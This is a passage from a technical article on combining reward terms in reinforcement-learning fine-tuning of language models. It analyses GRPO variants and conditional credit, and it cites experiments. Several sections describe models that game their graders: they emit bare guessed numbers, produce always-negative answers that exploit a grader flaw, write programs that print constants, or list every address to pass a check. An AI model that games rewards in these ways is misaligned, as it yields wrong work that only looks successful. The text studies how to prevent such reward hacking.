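Raising an answer's reward never lowers its advantage, so the bare number also has the higher average advantage. The advantages in a group always add up to zero. While some answers are unfinished, they receive much of the negative advantage, and calculations can become more common. Once unfinished answers have nearly disappeared, only a negative advantage for calculations can balance the bare number's positive one, so calculations decline.

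The researchers traced this numerically, starting from 50% unfinished answers, 5% bare numbers and 45% calculations. The share of calculations rose at first, then fell, and bare numbers reached 99% after 10,235 updates.

Whether this is gaming depends on what the customer actually values. If the hospital cares only about correct doses, it is gaming whenever ρ is above zero. If its true values are a weighted sum, with w_P for a correct dose and a smaller w_A for fitting on one line, it is gaming when

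$$\rho\, w_P > w_A$$

With true values of 0.9 and 0.1, ρ has to exceed 11%, the same threshold as in the opening example. The success rate in that example was only 10%, below the threshold, so a hospital that really valued the two terms at 0.9 and 0.1 would prefer the bare numbers. If it objects to them, its weights didn't match what it wanted. In the numerical run, ρ is 0.9, and the true value rises at first and then falls to 0.19, although a policy that always calculated would achieve 0.83.

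A reward with unequal weights isn't symmetric, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The researchers instead worked out numerically how large the auxiliary weight could be, as a fraction of the primary weight, before calculations lost. The table gives these limits for groups of eight when no answer can satisfy both terms.

| Success rate of calculations (ρ) | Dr. GRPO | GRPO, starting with 85% calculations | GRPO, starting with 60% bare numbers |
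|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

A limit of 1 means that any auxiliary weight below the primary weight is safe, and 0 means that bare numbers won even when the auxiliary weight was a thousandth of the primary weight. Dr. GRPO follows the comparison of average rewards exactly. GRPO tolerates larger auxiliary weights when calculations usually succeed, because normalisation also magnifies small differences in the customer's favour. In a group of seven correct calculations and one bare number, the bare number gets an advantage of −2.65 even if its reward is only slightly lower. On harder prompts, groups without a correct answer become common and the safe range shrinks. At a success rate of 0.2 or less, bare numbers won at every weight tested, even when the policy started with 85% calculations.

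A customer usually sets one weight for the whole dataset. If some prompts are that hard, then under this model no positive weight is safe for every prompt.

### Where the theorem stops applying

Real training differs from the theorem's setting in ways that could help or hurt the primary term. The theorem treats a single prompt, while a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt. A habit of calculating learned on easy cases might therefore carry over to hard ones, and a habit of guessing learned on hard cases might carry over to easy ones. The theorem also follows the average update and leaves out sampling noise, any KL penalty and the usual limit on how far one batch can move the policy.

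Its conclusion is about the long run, which can take many updates to reach. With η = 0.8, ρ = 0.5 and a starting mix of 80% unfinished answers, 19% calculations and 1% bare numbers, bare numbers took about a million updates to reach 99%. The step sizes aren't comparable with those used to train a language model, but a real run of a few hundred steps could well end before the auxiliary behaviour takes over.

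The most important restriction is that no kind of answer satisfies both terms more often than the bare number does. This is unrealistic for many formats. Suppose the policy could also write out its calculation and then fill in a labelled field, with a 91% chance of the right dose and the format always correct. With the two terms weighted equally, the expected reward would be 0.955, compared with 0.55 for a bare number. The model would probably learn the format first, because it would get the format right more often than the dose. Once every answer had the right format, only differences in correctness would affect the updates. Rewarding brevity is less likely to lead to correct answers, because shortening an answer can remove the reasoning that makes it correct. In the training runs in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, bare guesses became dominant even though short correct solutions existed.

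The problem also depends on pass/fail scoring. If the primary term gives graded scores, even failed answers in a group usually differ on it, so the weights still have some effect. In *Decomposer*, Kim, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn digital note data into short music programs. One term measured how accurately the program reproduced the notes, and the other measured how readable its code was. Both scores rose together, and increasing the weight on readability made the code more readable and less accurate, as expected. Graded scoring may not be the only reason, because Kim and colleagues normalised each term separately instead of using plain GRPO. They also first trained the model on example programs. Without this step, it rarely wrote a program that ran, and reinforcement learning led it to write short lists of notes that ran but captured little of the music.

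## Experiments with weights, normalisation and conditional credit

In the two-reward model, a small auxiliary weight protects the primary task only if the policy succeeds at that task fairly often. Training runs on language models are consistent with this. In the paper that introduced GDPO, Liu and colleagues trained three reasoning models on 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a response of at most 4,000 tokens earned another. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was earning nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, and its correctness dipped over the same period before recovering.

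They then tried to prioritise correctness by lowering the length weight on a 7-billion-parameter model. Under GRPO, cutting the weight from 1.0 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a hard maths competition, by at most 0.4 percentage points. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. One possible explanation is normalisation, which cancels the weight when only length varies within a group. This happens when the answers are all wrong or all right. The second case must have been common, because the model already solved 94% of the problems in the MATH test.

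### A weight that held on one model and failed on another

*Multi-Reward Hacking* tested harder conditions, training two Qwen3 models on difficult mathematics problems with at most 512 tokens per answer. One auxiliary term rewarded any answer under 200 tokens. Another rewarded any negative final answer, which imitates a flaw in a grader, since only about 5% of the correct answers are negative. The table gives pass@4, the share of 1,498 new problems for which at least one of four answers was correct. MO-GRPO normalises each reward term separately, and conditional credit gives the auxiliary reward only when the answer is correct.

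| Reward | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answer, 1.7B | Negative answer, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Plain average | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 auxiliary | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
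| Conditional credit | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

With the plain average and the brevity term, the 4B model's answers shrank to nine tokens, just an answer template with a guessed number. Its accuracy on a single try was 0.207, and three more tries added almost nothing, presumably because it kept guessing the same number. It still beat the starting model, but that model's answers averaged 497 tokens, so the length limit probably cut many of them off.

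Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 failed with the brevity term on both models. With the negative-answer term, they worked on the 4B model but failed on the 1.7B model. The researchers also tried auxiliary weights up to 0.5 on the 1.7B model. Smaller weights delayed the shift to negative answers, but every run on that model ended with nearly all answers negative. A weight that works on one model may therefore fail on another.

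Stopping a trial early can also miss a collapse in accuracy. When the researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the plain average with the negative-answer term, its accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training for most of the run, then fell to 0.044, compared with 0.708 for the latter.

Taking the minimum of the two scores rewards an answer only when it satisfies both terms. This failed because correct long answers get no reward, just like wrong short ones. Under the brevity term, a policy that reasons at length gets nothing, while a bare guess is sometimes right and then gets the full reward. Under the negative-answer term, only about one prompt in twenty could produce any reward. The 1.7B model learned slowly from those few prompts, and the 4B model learned to answer with negative numbers. For pass/fail scores, multiplication gives the same result as the minimum,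 so a customer who writes `name * email` should expect the same weakness if both checks are strict.

The same pattern appeared in programming. The primary term rewarded passing all the tests, and the auxiliary term rewarded running in under 60 milliseconds. With the plain average, pass@4 fell from 0.176 to 0.096 on the 1.7B model and from 0.459 to 0.350 on the 4B model. Some of the programs printed a constant without reading their input. With conditional credit, pass@4 reached 0.355 on the 1.7B model and 0.595 on the 4B model, about the same as with correctness-only training (0.325 and 0.593). There were only 185 test problems, so the small differences could be chance. Conditional credit also cut the mean running time from 359 to 307 milliseconds on the 1.7B model and from 486 to 434 on the 4B model. When the time limit was 3 milliseconds, which no correct program met, pass@4 fell to 0.000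 and 0.108 with the plain average but stayed at 0.335 and 0.585 with conditional credit.

### Normalising each term separately

GRPO adds the scores and then normalises the total. GDPO normalises each term within the group first, adds the results using the customer's weights, and finally rescales all the advantages in the batch together:

$$A = \frac{\tilde{A} - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(\tilde{A})}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(\tilde{A})}, \qquad \tilde{A} = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_k - \text{mean}_{\text{group}}(r_k)}{\text{std}_{\text{group}}(r_k)}$$

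This order preserves some of the information that GRPO loses. In a group of eight wrong dose answers, four of which fit on one line, GRPO gives the short ones an advantage of +1 whatever the length weight. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for length, GDPO gives them +0.1 before the final rescaling, which divides every group by the same number. If one of the long answers is correct, it gets +2.28 on the same scale, so groups that differ only in length have much less influence than under GRPO. But nothing in those groups opposes the small push towards short answers, which may be why halving the length weight barely changed the behaviour of Liu's models under GDPO either.

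GDPO modestly outperformed GRPO in its own paper. On tool calling, averaged over five runs, accuracy was 32.8% against 30.2% for a 1.5B model and 40.9% against 39.2% for a 3B model. In mathematics, GDPO was more accurate in 10 of 15 comparisons, with its largest lead, 6.3 points, on AIME. But all three GDPO-trained models scored 0.4 to 6.8 points below their starting versions on AIME, so the length limit still reduced accuracy on the hardest problems. When Liu and colleagues kept GRPO but removed its division by the standard deviation, the 1.5B model never learned the required tool-calling format.

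MO-GRPO, proposed by Ichihara and colleagues, is close to GDPO but does not rescale across the batch at the end. In *Multi-Reward Hacking* it failed in all eight combinations of model and auxiliary term. *Multi-Reward Hacking* did not test GDPO, and several differences could explain why GDPO fared better in Liu's experiments. Liu's limit of 4,000 tokens left room for reasoning that the 200-token limit in *Multi-Reward Hacking* often didn't, and Liu's models were much better at their problems from the start.

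The two-reward model also suggests that compatibility between the terms affects which behaviour is learned. Suppose calculations that fail to satisfy both terms still give the right dose 90% of the time. With groups of eight, MO-GRPO eliminates calculation if fewer than 18% of answers satisfy both terms. Above 18%, the outcome depends on which behaviour is more common at the start.

Independent tests of GDPO have given conflicting results. In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 base models on correctness and length. GDPO lowered the 4B model's average accuracy from 25.8% to 13.4% and the 8B model's from 33.3% to 14.7%, while nearly all their answers met the length limit. That looks like the takeover in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, but a version that still normalised each term separately and omitted the final rescaling reached 38.8% and 45.4%. Either the rescaling caused the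 drop or the GDPO runs failed for some other reason. Liu and colleagues, however, had found that training occasionally failed without the rescaling. On tool calling, Jiang and colleagues found GDPO slightly better than GRPO on the summed reward, at 52.7% against 51.0% for a 3B model and 60.1% against 58.4% for a 7B model.

A method that earns a higher training reward isn't necessarily better. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju, 2026) compared three methods on tool calling with a 1.5B model. The paper's own method, WAS-PO, normalises each reward term across the whole batch, then removes the correlation between terms before adding them. This is meant to avoid counting the same quality twice. Training rewards in the table are comparable only within a row, because each added term raises the maximum reward.

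| Terms | Training reward: GRPO | GDPO | WAS-PO | Accuracy on new prompts: GRPO | GDPO | WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.986 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.479 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| 3 | 1.013 | 1.089 | 1.130 | 0.397 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| 4 | 1.116 | 1.257 | 1.306 | 0.519 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

With four terms, ranking the methods by training reward gives the reverse of their order by accuracy. However, the accuracy comparison covers only two runs per method, and the figures for GRPO and GDPO are practically equal. GDPO's lead with three terms is also uncertain, because GRPO's accuracy varied widely between runs.

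The auxiliary terms in this study added reward only when the accuracy score was above zero, which made them nearly duplicates. When all four answers in a group earned some accuracy credit, their length scores could differ by only a few hundredths, yet GDPO would scale those differences up to full size. Olaleye and colleagues suggest that such noise may drive part of GDPO's updates.

Removing the correlation has a worse side effect. For two terms with weights a and b, where a is larger, WAS-PO gives the lighter term a negative weight when their correlation exceeds

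$$\rho^* = \frac{2ab}{a^2 + b^2}$$

With weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. On school mathematics problems, the researchers rewarded a prescribed answer phrase only when the answer was right, which made the correlation about 0.98 early in training. The policy learned to leave the phrase out, and the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising. Conditional credit creates this kind of correlation, so a team that uses it shouldn't also remove the correlation.

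### Weights that change during training

Several 2026 methods adjust the weights as the policy learns. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, set each weight in proportion to the term's coefficient of variation, its standard deviation divided by its mean. For a pass/fail term that a fraction p of answers satisfy, this is

$$\text{CV} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

If 10% of answers are correct and 50% are short, the values are 3 and 1, so correctness gets 75% of the weight. The rule gives more weight to whatever is rarer, which can be an exploit. At the start of the negative-answer experiment, the 1.7B model was correct on 6.8% of tries and gave negative answers on 0.7%, so SAW would have put about 76% of the weight on negative answers.

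He and colleagues did not test a case like that, and their gains were small. On tool calling, SAW added 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points to GRPO or GDPO. On summaries of forum posts, it raised the total score from 18.20 to 18.80 out of 20 with GRPO and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO, but the same Gemini model gave both the training rewards and the test scores. In tool calling, the correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, before the format reward had risen much, so a customer can't assume that format is the easier term to learn.

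Wang and colleagues, in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, reduce a term's weight as its average score approaches the maximum. Their method, SA-MRPO, normalises each term separately, as GDPO does, and replaces the weight w with

$$\tilde{w} = w\,(1 - s)^{\gamma}$$

where s is the average score as a fraction of its possible range. With γ = 0.75, a length score that is 95% satisfied and a correctness score that is 40% satisfied, correctness gets more than six times the weight of length. They compared this with other methods on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The table averages four mathematics tests over two or three training runs per method.

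| Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.8 | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2 | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6 | 487 |
| DVAO | 40.0 | 508 |
| SAW | 47.4 | 855 |
| SA-MRPO | 49.9 | 856 |

Only SA-MRPO beat the starting model, and the test's 4,096-token limit may have lowered the starting model's score. Answers from SA-MRPO and SAW were also about 75% longer than GDPO's, so part of their lead over GDPO may come from enforcing brevity less strictly, which a smaller fixed weight might also achieve. Length doesn't explain the whole lead, because GRPO's answers were nearly as long but far less accurate. In a separate comparison with GDPO on other models, SA-MRPO was more accurate in 12 of 15 cases and exceeded the length limit more often in 10.

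DVAO, the method that Jiang and colleagues proposed, gives more weight to terms that vary more within a group. Substituting their weights into the formula for the advantage shows how little this changes:

$$A_{\text{DVAO}} = \frac{r_{\text{sum}} - \text{mean}(r_{\text{sum}})}{\sum_k w_k \sigma_k}$$

DVAO uses the same numerator as GRPO but divides it by the weighted sum of the terms' standard deviations instead of the standard deviation of the total. It therefore ranks the answers in a group in the same order as GRPO and makes smaller updates when the terms conflict. When only length varies, the two methods give identical advantages and the weight again cancels out. Jiang and colleagues reported that DVAO balanced accuracy and length best, with 42.2% accuracy on the 4B model against 39.0% for GRPO on the summed reward. In Wang's comparison, DVAO was less accurate than GDPO, SAW and SA-MRPO.

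### Penalties and constraints

Under GRPO, a penalty for long answers is equivalent to a bonus for short ones. Subtracting 0.1 from every long answer and adding 0.1 to every short one produce rewards that differ by a constant, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's mean. A penalty has a different effect only if it targets the shortcut itself, for example by deducting points when an answer gives a dose with no calculation. The policy may then find another shortcut, as Ji and colleagues saw when their medical model switched from giving short answers to skipping its searches.

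*Multi-Reward Hacking* found no KL penalty that prevented the collapse and still let the model learn. With a coefficient of 0.01, training on the plain average collapsed as before. With a coefficient of 1, the 1.7B model barely learned, and its single-try accuracy was still 0.07 after training. The researchers tested no values in between.

They also tested a constraint that rewarded brevity until half the answers were short, then cut the brevity weight to zero within about twenty steps, leaving correctness as the only reward. The 4B model still ended with nine-token answers and a pass@4 of 0.222. By the time the brevity reward ended, bare guesses had probably become so common that the policy rarely sampled a worked solution it could recover from. Removing a bad term late in training may therefore not undo its effects.

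### Conditional credit

The most successful remedy in these experiments changes which answers can earn the auxiliary reward. *Multi-Reward Hacking* calls its version trust-anchored gating, or TAG. With a primary score R_P, an auxiliary score R_A and a bonus size λ, the reward is

$$R = R_P \cdot \frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1 + \lambda}$$

With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 whether it is short or long, a correct long answer earns 0.5, and a correct short answer earns 1. The researchers prove that, in the two-reward model, GRPO with this kind of reward drives the policy towards calculating from any starting mix and for any positive λ, as long as calculations sometimes succeed. Their theorem predicts the opposite outcome for a plain average.

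The training results are mostly consistent with this. On the 4B model with the brevity term, conditional credit shortened answers from 310 tokens to 175, while pass@4 fell only from 0.634 to 0.581. Single-try accuracy fell somewhat more, from 0.503 to 0.438. When the reward combined correctness, brevity and negative answers, accuracy was 0.452 with conditional credit, compared with 0.018 with the plain average.

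Conditional credit doesn't stop a policy from writing short wrong answers. On the 1.7B model, 39% of answers were both short and wrong, compared with about 7% after correctness-only training. These answers earned no reward, but a policy can't predict which of its short answers will be right, so rewarding brevity in correct answers shortens the others too. Changing λ between 0.25 and 4 made little difference to accuracy, which stayed between 0.254 and 0.282, compared with 0.310 for correctness-only training.

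Single-try accuracy fell more on two Llama models, from 0.766 with correctness alone to 0.657 and 0.627 with conditional credit for answers under 128 tokens. The constraint that had failed on Qwen also kept accuracy above 0.6 on both Llama models, so conditional credit had no clear advantage there. If reasoning needs more tokens than the auxiliary term allows, rewarding brevity lowers accuracy even when only correct answers earn the reward.

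Liu and colleagues tested conditional credit in a setting where the plain sum had not caused a collapse, and the benefit was correspondingly smaller. On AIME, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7% under GDPO and from 50.2% to 53.3% under GRPO. The share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3% under GDPO and from 2.1% to 29.2% under GRPO. Averaged over five tests, accuracy rose by 1.4 points under GDPO and didn't change under GRPO. The clearer gain was in control over answer length, because once the length reward required a correct answer, lowering its weight steadily increased the share of overlong answers, as one would expect.

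### Choosing the primary term

Conditional credit makes the whole reward depend on the primary check, so a policy that can game that check gets the primary credit and the bonus too. Suppose the email check tests only whether the output contains the right address. A model that lists every address in the document passes, and it can then collect the credit for the name as well.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* proposes a test for choosing the primary term when the choice isn't obvious. The researchers train a separate copy of the starting model on each term alone for 300 steps, then measure each copy's per-token KL divergence from the starting model, averaged over text that the trained copy writes. The term whose copy diverges least becomes the primary one. They reason that an exploit usually requires text the starting model almost never wrote, such as a bare guess or a program that exits at once.

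The test selected correctness as the primary term in all eight combinations of model and auxiliary term. The auxiliary terms caused between 2.8 and 23 times as much drift as correctness did. The result depends on which model's text is used to measure the divergence, because text from the starting model seldom contains the new behaviour. When the researchers used the starting model's text, the 4B model's drift was 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness, which would have made brevity the primary term.

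Low drift isn't evidence that a term measures the real task, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee agreement with the true goal. A term that rewards answering in English would hardly change a model that already does so, and the test would rank it above correctness. Most customers know which term is primary, so the test may be more useful to them as a warning that another term encourages unusual behaviour. The test also requires an extra training run per term and the token probabilities of both models.

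### Rewriting a hosted grader

On a hosted service, the customer controls the formula but not the optimiser, which the provider controls. GDPO, SAW, DVAO and SA-MRPO all need the separate scores of other answers in the group or batch, and the optimiser doesn't receive these if the grader returns one number per answer. Conditional credit needs only the scores of the answer being graded, so the customer can write it as an ordinary formula.

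OpenAI's grader for names and email addresses uses `(name + email) / 2`. To make the email primary, a customer can write `email * (1 + name) / 2`, which is the TAG formula with λ = 1.

| Output | `(name + email) / 2` | `email * (1 + name) / 2` |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1 | 1 |
| Email right, name score 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Name right, email wrong | 0.5 | 0 |
| Email wrong, name score 0 | 0 | 0 |

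The formulas give the same reward whenever the email is right, even if the name is only partly right. They differ only in how much they reward a name when the email is wrong. Suppose one answer in a group of four has the right email and a name score of 0, and the other three have the right name and a wrong email. The average gives all four a reward of 0.5, so the update is zero. The rewritten formula gives the answer with the right email an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58.

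The rewritten formula is less useful when the email is rarely right. If only 2% of emails are right, every answer earns zero in 85% of groups of eight, and the model learns nothing from those groups about emails or names. The average would at least teach it to copy names. If 20% of emails are right, every answer earns zero in only 17% of groups. A customer could reach that rate by starting with easier documents or by first training the model to imitate correct records.

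A customer could also give a little credit for the name even when the email is wrong, with `0.9 * email * (1 + name) / 2 + 0.1 * name`. In a group with no correct email, GRPO scales that small credit up to full size. This does little harm here, because copying a name doesn't stop a model from copying an email, but a similar credit for brevity would bring back the bare guesses. For the same reason, OpenAI's original average is much less risky than an average of correctness and brevity, and a customer who values a name without an email has good reason to keep the original average.

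The formula needs more care when the primary score allows partial credit. With λ = 1, an answer that is 90% correct but too long scores 0.45, while one that is 50% correct and short scores 0.5. Lowering λ to 0.25 raises the first score to 0.72 and leaves the second at 0.5. Alternatively, the customer can give the bonus only when the primary score reaches a threshold. Liu and colleagues did this in a programming experiment, where a program had to pass every test before its length counted.
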